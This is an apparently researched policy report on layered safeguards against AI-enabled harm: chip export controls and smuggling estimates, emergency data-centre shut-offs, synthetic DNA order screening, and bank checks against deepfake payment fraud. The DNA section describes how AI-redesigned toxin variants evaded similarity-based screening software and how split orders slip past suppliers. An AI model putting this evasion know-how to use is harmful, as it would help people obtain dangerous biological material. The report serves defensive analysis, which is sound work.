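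Its legal basis is uncertain. BIS used to advise companies that renting out computing capacity was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had backed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress. BIS now maintains that its October 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks at length. A data centre that relied on the earlier advice would have a reasonable case in court.

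Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional party leaders agreed in early December 2026 to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and includes its own provisions on remote access. The Match Act covers chipmaking machines. None of the three had become law by 4 December.

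The chip industry's trade association had called the tracking requirement "potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it. At the end of November, Nvidia announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install its software, which can report the location of chips for government audits.

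### How much gets through

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It estimates that chips with the combined processing power of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure would be about a third of all the compute in China.

Epoch combined two estimates of the number of smuggled chips. The first starts from indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents as diverted or missing. Epoch discounted this total for allegations that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the estimated number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles, for a median of 700,000.

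The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is discovered. Epoch's central guess, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, is about 25%, with a range of 10% to 80%. The two calculations are also not fully independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, and the second uses a method and several inputs from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) gives a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000. The newsletter ChinaTalk started from that figure to reach its own total of 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Because the three estimates overlap, their similarity is weaker evidence that they are accurate than it would be if they were independent.

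Customs records are a better check because they come from a different source. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling, but it does not show what was inside the servers.

In the biggest case, prosecutors accuse several people at the server maker Supermicro of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a front company that sent them on to China. The indictment traces $510 million worth of them to China, and no court has tested the allegations yet. A plea deal in a smaller case, against the firm Hao Global, covers 1,776 chips. Reporters have found that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could count only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The rest may have gone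 to China, but nobody has proved it.

Chinese companies may get more computing power from renting chips than from smuggling them, and until November 2026 most people considered renting legal. Tan reports that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia, and that Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000. According to w.media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026), ByteDance planned to use 36,000 chips there, roughly a hundred times the new threshold. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the total. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates it at between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is close to the maximum possible, since it assumes that Chinese companies rent nearly all the computing power that American AI developers do not.

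The November rule should reduce these rentals, because a data centre is much easier to find than a smuggler and needs a steady supply of new chips. Existing centres have until mid-February 2027 to obtain licences, so it is too early to measure the effect.

### Emergency shut-off of a data centre

Licences and identity checks apply before anyone gets the computing power. Once a harmful program is running, the remaining option is to switch off the machines it runs on.

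The data centre's operator can stop a customer's machines fastest. Cloud contracts usually allow the operator to suspend a customer who breaks its terms, and its staff can close an account and stop the machines within minutes if they know which account to close, which is another reason to check customers' identities in advance. Turning off the whole building would also cut off every other customer, and these might include hospitals and banks.

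No US federal law clearly lets an official shut down a data centre because of what an AI system is doing there. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act allows the president to block dealings in which foreigners have an interest, but he must first declare an emergency, and the law is poorly suited to cases where the customer is American. A judge can issue an injunction, but that would probably take hours at best, and it can only be issued against someone the court can identify. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to promptly shut down the machines a customer was using to train or run a powerful model, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Export law does not let officials shut down a data centre either. The November rule gives data centres 90 days to get a licence, and those that do not may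 face restrictions on future exports.

A shut-off works best against a training run, which needs many closely connected chips, though developers regularly save the partly trained model and can resume elsewhere. It is much less effective against a finished model, which is a file that can run wherever someone has copied it. Cloud companies spread services over several sites so that customers hardly notice when one goes down, and this can also keep a harmful program running. Officials would have to identify every site and persuade several operators, perhaps in several countries, to act at nearly the same time. If the model were open-weight, they could not list all the copies. Shutting down the machines behind one attack may still interrupt it and give the victims some time, but it does not remove the capability.

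### Cheaper computing

The main objection to controlling compute is that reaching a given level of capability takes less of it each year. Hardware gets cheaper and algorithms improve, so a threshold that blocks dangerous models today will later miss equally dangerous ones.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and training uses perhaps 40% of that. A cluster at the November threshold, equivalent to 750 H100s, would therefore need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. In a hundred days it could perform about 2.6 × 10^24, roughly one thirty-eighth as many. Faster chips would not change these figures, because the threshold counts processing power and not the number of chips, but better algorithms would reduce the operations needed for a given capability. If they cut that number to a tenth every two years, the capability would come within a limit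 after 2 × log10(operations needed ÷ operations allowed) years. For a ratio of 38, that is a little over three years. Mosaic claimed to have cut the cost of matching GPT-3 at the same rate, though part of its saving may have come from better hardware.

Regulators can lower the compute threshold as algorithms improve, but it then applies to more and more ordinary businesses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that thresholds must change, and adds that someone might find a way to greatly improve a finished model with little extra compute. Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do.

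Defenders of the controls reply that three years is worth having if people use it to prepare. They also argue that chips limit both whether someone can train a model and how much they can do with it. Most AI compute goes into running models. A group with a few chips might run a handful of copies of a hacking agent, while a company with a large data centre could run many thousands. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so well-supplied developers will usually reach the next dangerous capability first and can warn others about it.

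The strength of the second reply depends on the harm. Limits on scale matter for an attack on thousands of companies at once, but very little if one accurate answer is enough, as it might be for someone who lacks a single step in making a pathogen. The first reply is hard to test. Open models, many of them Chinese, trail the best closed ones by only a few months, which suggests that the controls have not caused much delay. But Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on chips in Southeast Asia, so the short lag is evidence about leaky controls, and well-enforced ones might cause a longer delay.

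### Misuse and rivalry between states

American chip controls mostly aim at a rival state. When BIS published the November rule, the chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP said it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race". The rule applies to companies according to where they or their parents are headquartered, so it does not limit how many chips a fraudster in Ohio can rent. It also exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. The tariff on the H200 and the cap tied to American sales are trade policy. Tan describes licences as bargaining tools that the administration has already traded, in part, for Chinese rare earth minerals. Others will find it hard to rely on these controls as a safeguard if the government may give them up in its next negotiation.

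The controls help less directly against misuse. If they slow down Chinese developers, powerful open-weight models may reach criminals everywhere somewhat later. They could also keep compute from a hostile military or intelligence service, whose misuse the developer's own safeguards cannot prevent. The 2024 proposal was better suited to stopping ordinary criminals, because it covered all foreign customers and singled out malicious hacking. But it would have missed Americans, and a criminal who rents a few chips to run a downloaded model looks much like any other small customer.

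### The five questions

1. Which step does it block? All three measures resemble avoidance. Location reports count as a layer only if someone goes looking for the missing chips. An emergency shut-off is a defence or a remedy, depending on whether the first harm has already happened.

2. Whom does it stop? The controls mainly hinder large organisations that want to train a new model or run very many copies, and that have headquarters in the listed countries. They do little against small groups, domestic criminals or accidents at American companies.

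3. What failure does it share with other layers? A convincing shell company can fool the chip seller, the cloud company and the licensing officer alike, since all of them rely on the same ownership records. They also depend on one enforcement agency. CNAS found that BIS's enforcement budget had fallen in real terms even as its duties grew. Trained refusals fail for different reasons, but a downloaded model running on a few privately owned chips escapes both.

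4. How fast does it act? Once in place, a refused licence or a blocked account works immediately. Writing the rules is slow, and the gap between the proposal on cloud customers and the first binding rule on remote access was nearly three years. An operator can stop a known customer in minutes, while a government might need days to find the legal power to make it do so.

5. How has anyone tested it, and at what cost? The smuggling estimates are the closest thing to a test, and they show substantial leakage with great uncertainty about its size. Red teams could try to rent chips through shell companies, and operators could rehearse stopping one program at several sites. The costs include lost sales, extra work for cloud companies and less privacy for their customers. Tan adds the risk of retaliation from China, which makes 93% of the world's magnets, and of pushing other countries towards Chinese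 chips that no American rule covers.

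## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Limits on computing power do little to prevent a harm that needs only one accurate answer, such as a design for a toxin or a virus. But to make anything from that design, a person needs DNA with the right sequence, and most laboratories buy theirs from companies that make it to order. The customer uploads a string of letters representing nucleotides, and the company builds the molecule and ships it. The order is therefore a chokepoint between a digital design and a physical molecule, and the supplier can refuse it whether the design came from an AI model or a book.

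Concern about synthetic DNA is older than today's AI. In 2002, scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that they had built a working poliovirus from synthetic DNA, using its published sequence and no live virus. One of them said the work was meant as a warning. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces most later American policy to that result.

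### The two checks

Suppliers of synthetic DNA check both what a customer orders and who the customer is. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, notes that an order gives the supplier both pieces of information.

The sequence check is mostly automatic. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins and flags close matches. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, the software compares both the DNA sequence and the protein it encodes, because different sequences can encode the same protein.

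The supplier also checks the customer, confirming that the buyer is who they claim to be, that their institution exists and that their stated purpose makes sense. People who order dangerous sequences often have legitimate reasons. A vaccine laboratory, for example, may need part of a virus's genome, but the supplier cannot tell from the sequence alone whether the buyer works on vaccines.

The check on the customer depends partly on the check on the sequence. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes the usual process at such companies in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. If the software flags a sequence, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use. If the software misses a dangerous sequence, the supplier does not investigate, so its protection is little more than the software and whatever it learned about the customer when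 he opened an account.

Companies started screening voluntarily, partly to head off badly written laws, but soon argued about cost. In 2009 one industry group wanted human experts to examine the closest match for each order, while two large manufacturers proposed a faster and cheaper automatic comparison with a preselected list of dangerous sequences, which they would keep up to date. Critics said the cheaper method would catch less than many firms' existing checks, and the manufacturers withdrew their proposal within months. The US government's first guidance, issued in 2010, was also voluntary. Gammack calls the resulting arrangement "largely an honor system".

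### Test purchases

The simplest way to test a supplier is to order something it should question. In 2006, a reporter for the British newspaper *The Guardian* used an invented company name to buy a short piece of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a house in London. Epstein and colleagues note that he had consulted scientists to make the piece as harmless as possible, and that companies did not screen such short pieces at the time.

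In a larger test, recounted by Epstein and colleagues, researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ordered fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them. The industry disputed what this proved. A supplier may ship such a fragment because its software missed the match, or because its staff saw the match and trusted the buyer. Only the missed match is a failure of the sequence check, and trusting the buyer may not be a failure if the buyer had good credentials. The test does not show how these suppliers would treat a stranger with no scientific connections, and it took place before the software repairs and the binding rules described below.

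### AI-redesigned proteins

Similarity-based screening catches a dangerous sequence only if it resembles one already in the database. AI tools for protein design could produce dangerous sequences that don't. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Design tools, which are useful for making new medicines, can change much of the chain in ways meant to preserve the shape. A redesigned toxin might still be poisonous but differ too much from the original for the software to flag it.

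A Microsoft-led team, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), tested this possibility in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science*. They used freely available design tools to create variants of harmful proteins, then ran the corresponding DNA sequences through screening software that suppliers use. They created about 76,000 variants of 72 proteins, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. The software flagged nearly all the original proteins but missed many of the redesigned ones. Some screening programs did much better than others.

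The researchers told the makers of the screening software about the flaw before they told the public. They borrowed this practice from cybersecurity, where people who find a flaw usually give the manufacturer time to fix it. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* describes ten months of confidential work that ended with a patch distributed to DNA companies around the world. The preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* reports that the patched tools detected an average of 97% of the variants that computer measures rated as more likely to keep their function.

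The whole test took place on computers, so nobody knows how many of the proteins would have worked. If most would have failed, the original gap was less dangerous than the number of missed variants suggests. The 97% also depends on how software picked out the variants of concern, and it is an average over several tools, so a supplier with a weaker tool would do worse. Several of the researchers work for companies that make the screening tools or sell DNA. They had the access needed to repair the software, but an outside examiner would be a better judge of the result.

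Two later studies are mildly reassuring. A laboratory experiment with harmless proteins suggested that current design tools may not be able to change a protein enough to evade the repaired software while keeping the protein working. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026) then tested four repaired tools on short pieces of the DNA sequences for 5,505 of the redesigned proteins. Two handled pieces as short as 50 nucleotides without further changes. Of the others, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better. The researchers released their detailed data only on request, because it could help someone evade screening.

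They also expect the repaired tools to get worse over time. All four depend on resemblance to known sequences, so a design tool that could make working proteins with very little resemblance would weaken them all at once. A supplier could not avoid this common-cause failure by buying a second screening tool of the same kind. In September 2025, researchers published complete AI-designed genomes for a virus that infects bacteria. *ADAPT*, a proposal for a programme to detect AI-designed threats, notes that these genomes stayed close enough to the natural virus for existing methods to recognise them.

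The usual proposal is to screen for what a sequence does rather than what it looks like. *Beyond sequence similarity* argues that this should be feasible because working proteins must obey physical and chemical constraints that software can learn. It suggests starting with toxins, the easiest case. In July 2026, though, Wittmann and colleagues wrote that no such tool was ready for everyday use. They doubt that the sequence alone will be enough to screen very short pieces, and expect suppliers to also need information about the customer and related orders.

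### Ten dangerous orders in a million

Dangerous orders are extremely rare, which makes screening harder. According to Science News, James Diggans, who is responsible for biosecurity at the DNA supplier Twist Bioscience, said that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that suppliers receive a million orders, of which ten are dangerous. If their software catches 95% of dangerous orders and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will flag roughly 1,000 harmless orders for every dangerous one it catches.

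| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous orders | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Harmless orders | about 10,000 | about 990,000 | 999,990 |

The software raises about 10,000 alarms, of which nine or ten are real, so a flagged order has about a one in a thousand chance of being dangerous, even though the tool sounds very accurate. If each alarm takes half an hour to investigate, the suppliers need about 5,000 hours, or two to three people full time for a year.

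Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99% would catch only 0.4 more dangerous orders on average. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would remove 9,000 alarms and let staff examine the remaining 1,000 more carefully.

The customer check can do much of this sorting. Suppose it clears 99% of the harmless orders that the software flagged but also wrongly clears 10% of the dangerous ones. About 100 harmless orders and 8.6 dangerous ones remain, few enough to refuse or report, and roughly one in 13 is dangerous. But screening now stops 85.5% of the dangerous orders, down from 95%.

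Planted orders test a supplier's staff as well as its software. They are useful because an employee who has cleared 900 honest customers in a row may stop looking closely, and because a supplier that sees hardly any real attacks cannot use them to measure its detection rate.

### The US policy of November 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening (NSTM-6). It replaced a 2024 framework that had also tied screening to federal research money but relied on suppliers to declare that they complied. Screening under the older framework was to cover sequences of at least 200 nucleotides at first, with the threshold falling to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The replacement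 came 15 months late, and suppliers spent that time unsure what they had to do. On 2 October 2026, Ram (2026) warned in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that a stricter standard was due in 11 days and that the promised guidance on it had not appeared.

In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological risks, describes how the U.S. screening policy NSTM-6 works. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with a tool verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. The supplier must also verify its customers, report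 flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

The biggest change is that NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and try to defeat both screening tools and suppliers in red-team tests. The industry had asked for something similar. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292* (Mackelprang, 2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium recommended that federally funded buyers use only suppliers that had passed an outside assessment by January 2026.

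The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in a customer's own laboratory. Because the customer doesn't order the DNA from a supplier who could screen it, the machine itself must block any job that a verified screening tool has not authorised. It may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified.

A recipient that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, which gives universities a strong reason to control what their staff buy. The government can also use the False Claims Act, its main law against people who defraud it. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, and NTI says it will be fully in force in October 2027.

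The requirement's biggest gap is that it applies only to people who take federal money. Private companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals may still buy from anyone, and a person planning an attack is unlikely to have federal funding. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, about 25% of US research on human pathogens has no federal funding. Many suppliers serve both kinds of customers and may screen everyone because that is easier than running two systems. A supplier with only private customers has little reason to screen.

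Critics have found other gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*, gives the views of three American biosecurity experts. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the rules for machines apply only to new ones. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many already in use, but does not require it. Drew Endy of Stanford calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubts that NIST will have the money for so much work in so little time.

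Reporting is also difficult because attacks are rare. NTI says verified screening tools will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, while suppliers will report concerns they could not resolve. In the invented example, the FBI would receive 10,000 automatic reports, of which nine or ten would be real cases, unless NIST defines a flag strictly. Reports sent after the customer check would be slower but far more useful to investigators.

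### Bills in Congress and plans in Europe

An act of Congress could cover private buyers and would be harder for a later president to undo. Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741). *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, explains that the bill would require every supplier that sells to American customers to screen orders, and would set up audits and adversarial tests. The bill would also require a review of the government's other biosecurity powers.

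The House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced later, on 31 August 2026, and went to the Committee on Energy and Commerce, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). Its stated purpose is to make DNA synthesis more secure "in interstate and foreign commerce", so it too relies on regulating trade rather than on the terms of research grants. NTI sees strengths in each bill and wants Congress to combine them. Its preferred version would cover all suppliers, require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year, and let NIST test screening tools against AI-designed sequences.

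If the bills don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, sponsors would have to reintroduce them. NTI is aiming for a law early in the next Congress. Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. According to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for it in June 2026, together with leaders of American DNA manufacturers. AI companies have an interest in screening because checks by DNA suppliers let them rely somewhat less on their own safeguards, but the manufacturers are asking for rules that they themselves would have to follow.

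Britain began with voluntary guidance, which the government published in October 2024 and which covers every kind of buyer. The European Commission's proposed Biotech Act, published in December 2025, would legally require suppliers in the European Union to screen orders, including those from private buyers, whom NSTM-6 leaves out. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree on the text.

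### Cost, split orders and foreign suppliers

Screening costs money and delays some orders. DNA keeps getting cheaper but experts' time does not, so investigating an alarm can easily cost more than the profit on the order. Gammack complains that a supplier that skips screening may win the customer. This counts against voluntary screening, but not much against a rule that applies to every supplier. Free software could also help. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes an automated system that checks orders without exposing customers' designs, and argues that it would let governments regulate without putting their own companies at a disadvantage. People still have to investigate the alarms, and customers who work on pathogens will wait longer than others.

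Split orders are a harder problem. Someone could divide an order among several suppliers so that none sees the whole. According to 王's summary, Kevin Esvelt, the MIT biologist whose group ran the 1918 test, raises this objection to NSTM-6. The 50-nucleotide threshold helps because suppliers must now check much smaller pieces. Lowering it further would cause more false alarms, since a very short piece of a dangerous sequence may also occur in harmless ones. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) concede that checking only gene-length orders is no longer enough. Sentinel Bio is funding work on shorter sequences and on benchtop machines.

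It may be better for suppliers to compare their records. In 2004, the Harvard biologist George Church proposed a clearinghouse to look for related orders at different companies. The obstacle is that orders reveal inventions that customers want to keep secret. Under NSTM-6, flagged orders from different suppliers go to the same federal authorities, which is a small step towards Church's idea. But those authorities would not see pieces that nobody flags.

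Foreign suppliers limit what any one country can achieve by screening orders. In *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening*, Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues (2026) report that of more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction have screening that outsiders can identify. Some of the rest may screen without advertising it. There are far more DNA suppliers than makers of advanced AI chips, so the supply of synthetic DNA is much harder to control than the supply of computing power. In *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, Mehta and Hopkins (2026) hope that the size of the American market will persuade foreign companies to screen, but that could work only for suppliers that want American customers.

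Honest buyers need to know which suppliers are certified, but a public list also suggests which ones are not. Monrad and colleagues want policies to leave enough uncertainty that a criminal cannot easily tell which supplier might let an order through. This is easier once nearly all suppliers screen orders, and their target is for more than 80% to do so by 2030.

### Which attackers it stops

In August 2026 the research institute RAND set out nine mitigations against biological misuse and matched different measures to different kinds of attacker. Screening is one such measure, and its value depends heavily on who places the order.

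Screening works best against people without a laboratory or scientific credentials. An AI model may help them with a design, but it cannot give them an affiliation with a real institution that has a record of similar research. Repeated attempts are also riskier for them than for a hacker, because each suspicious order may leave a name, a payment and an address in a supplier's records. Most of these people would probably fail anyway for lack of practical skill, so some of the attacks that screening stops would never have succeeded.

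A trained scientist at a respected laboratory is harder to stop through screening because they can pass the customer check and may have a good excuse for ordering a dangerous sequence. Colleagues and the institution's safety officers are more likely than the DNA supplier to notice that something is wrong. Screening does almost nothing against a hostile government, which can make its own DNA.

Gronvall adds that people can modify existing DNA instead of ordering new DNA, and she wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparation. Disease surveillance and protective equipment also work regardless of how an attacker obtained the pathogen. Monrad and colleagues are expanding their work to other suppliers an attacker might need, including contract laboratories and collections of live pathogens. They say they would prioritize screening less if technical progress made it less reliable.

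### The five questions

1. Which step does it block? Screening is a defence if the harmful use is asking an AI model for the design, because it stops that design from becoming a physical substance. The customer check counts as a separate layer only if suppliers apply it seriously to orders that the software has not flagged.

2. Whom does it stop? It mainly stops individuals and small groups who have to buy DNA and cannot explain why they need it. It is much weaker against insiders and nearly useless against states. It does little about accidents in laboratories that hold a pathogen legitimately.

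3. What failure does it share with other layers? Most screening tools compare orders with known sequences, so one advance in protein design could weaken them all. Suppliers may also rely on the same identity documents, and under NSTM-6 they will all depend on NIST's list. Trained refusals in AI models fail for different reasons, so a supplier can still catch a design that a jailbroken or open-weight model produced.

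4. How fast does it act? Software can check an order before the company makes anything, and a supplier can hold a suspicious one for as long as it needs. Repairs to the software took ten months in the Microsoft-led project, longer than the four to seven months by which open models trail closed ones in hacking. The rules are slower still, with 20 years between the first calls for federally funded buyers to use only compliant suppliers and a policy that verifies compliance.

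5. How has anyone tested it, and at what cost? Researchers have tested the software on tens of thousands of redesigned proteins and the suppliers with purchases of 1918 influenza fragments. Neither test measured how often the complete system, with repaired software and an alert reviewer, would stop a real attacker. NIST's planned red-team tests could come closer, if Congress pays for them. The costs fall on suppliers, on university safety officers and on honest researchers whose orders take longer, and customers have to reveal more about their work.

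## Bank checks against fraud with cloned voices and faces

In mid-January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee had doubts, according to Fortune (2024), but set them aside after a video call with the finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were imitations. Police said the criminals had found video and audio of the real people on YouTube and used it to copy their voices, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported. Over about a week, the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25 million) to five bank accounts. He learned of the fraud only when he raised the matter with headquarters, Dezeen reports.

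The criminals got Arup's money by persuading someone with the authority to pay, not by breaking into its systems. Banks call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud, because the victim sends the money himself. But each payment, like an order for synthetic DNA, had to go through people who could have stopped it.

| Moment | Check | What it would have taken |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrives | Call-back | Phoning the finance chief on a number from Arup's own directory |
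| The employee prepares a transfer | Second approver | A colleague who was not on the call and wanted separate proof |
| He enters the account details | Payee name check | A mismatch between the name he typed and the name on the account |
| The bank receives the instruction | Hold | Noticing a series of large payments to unfamiliar accounts |
| The money arrives | Freeze | Blocking the five accounts before the criminals emptied them |

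The South China Morning Post reported that Arup declined to give details during the investigation, so it is unclear which of these checks were in place and failed. A check that worked only on the second or third transfer would still have prevented most of the loss.

### How the five checks work

A call-back takes the conversation away from the criminal. The consumer group Which? advises people to verify a request through contact details they already trust. Calling a number given in the suspicious message doesn't help, because the criminal will answer.

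A second approver helps only if they have independent evidence. If a colleague had joined the same video call, they would have seen the same convincing faces, and their approval would have added no further protection.

Britain's payee name check is called Confirmation of Payee. When a customer types the name of the person he wants to pay, his bank asks the receiving bank whether it matches the account and shows him the answer before he sends any money. The check is useful when a criminal poses as a house buyer's solicitor and supplies his own account number. *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the banks' trade body UK Finance, explains that the check does little against a fake investment firm, because the victim intends to pay that firm.

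Banks decide which payments to hold using software that flags unusual amounts, new payees and other signs of risk. Staff then phone customers and try to make them reconsider, which some staff call "breaking the spell". Before 30 October 2024, British banks had to complete most payments by the end of the next business day. They can now wait until the end of the fourth business day if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud and need time to investigate. They must tell the customer about the delay.

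The last safeguard is to freeze the stolen money, which depends on acting quickly. Criminals collect the money in the accounts of "mules", people who let others use their accounts, and soon move it to further accounts. In the first year of Britain's new reimbursement rule, banks recovered only 16% of the value of eligible claims. Much more can be recovered when a victim reports the fraud promptly. In March 2025, a finance director in Singapore sent about US$499,000 to Hong Kong after a video call with an imitation of his chief executive. Police in the two cities recovered the money, according to the Singapore police.

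### Making both banks pay

The reimbursement rule gives British banks a financial reason to run these checks well. Since October 2024, the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) has required a victim's bank to repay eligible losses, normally within five business days. The victim's bank can then claim half from the bank that received the money. The rule covers individuals, charities and very small businesses, up to £85,000 per claim, and banks may deduct up to £100. It excludes payments abroad, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges and most transfers between a customer's own accounts.

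Many large banks had already repaid victims under a voluntary code. The new liability changed more for receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing and so lost little by letting money mules open accounts. One firm that had not signed the code said the liability led its chief executive to review its fraud controls. The firm then added software to score risky payments and a way to hold them, and it monitored incoming money more closely.

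Arup is far too large to qualify for reimbursement under this rule, and even an eligible victim of a similar fraud could reclaim only £85,000 of a loss of about £20 million.

### Did the rule reduce fraud?

The PSR commissioned the official assessment, *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), from the consultancy Frontier Economics. It compares the rule's first year with April to December 2023, before banks knew the final terms. After adjusting for a regular summer peak, Frontier found that losses through Faster Payments, the main British system for instant transfers, fell by 21%, or £73 million a year.

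The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier had no unaffected group for comparison and relied on interviews and differences between firms. The five firms that had received the most fraud, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five that had received the least cut it by 23% at most, and some did not cut it at all. One would expect this difference if the rule worked, since the worst firms had the most to lose. But unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, so part of the difference may be chance. Fraud might also have grown without the rule, in which case the 21% understates the rule's effect.

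UK Finance's totals show APP losses rising by 19% in 2025, to £576 million, which seems to contradict the evaluation. The results differ mostly because Frontier counts a scam when the victim sends the money, while UK Finance counts it when the bank closes the claim. Victims of investment scams may take 18 months to report them, so many of the cases that banks closed in 2025 began before the rule. UK Finance also includes large businesses and payments abroad.

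The latest figures are harder to explain this way. In the first half of 2026, APP losses rose by another 22%, to £316 million, and cases by 25%, according to LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026). Losses grew by 29% for investment scams, but also by 24% for purchase scams, in which the goods never arrive, and by 73% for advance-fee scams, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026). Someone who has paid for a phone or a holiday rental usually notices fairly soon that it does not exist. In Frontier's data, which end in September 2025, the number of fraudulent transfers was already rising again that spring and summer, mostly in small amounts, so the early fall may not have lasted.

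The rule's effect on victims is clearer. Banks repaid 65% of losses after it took effect, up from 54%. The PSR (2026) reports 88%, but that figure excludes losses the rule does not cover. Repayment rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, though Frontier warns that differences in record-keeping explain some of the variation.

### Singapore and Australia

A British bank can delay a payment for a few days, but a customer who still believes the criminal may insist on making it. Singapore went further with its Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025. If police reasonably believe that someone is about to send money to a scammer, they can order banks to restrict that person's accounts. An order lasts up to 30 days, and police can extend it up to five times. The person can appeal and can ask for access to money for daily needs.

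The government presents this power as a last resort for people who have ignored every warning. It is still severe, because police can keep adults who have done nothing illegal from their own savings. It can also help only if somebody notices the scam before the money is sent. In the Arup case, headquarters learned of the scam only after the money had gone.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, puts duties on companies involved earlier in the fraud. Once a minister designates their industries, banks, phone companies and digital platforms must take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams, with fines of around A$50 million or more for serious failures. The law also protects a company from being sued for blocking suspected scam activity in good faith for up to 28 days while it investigates.

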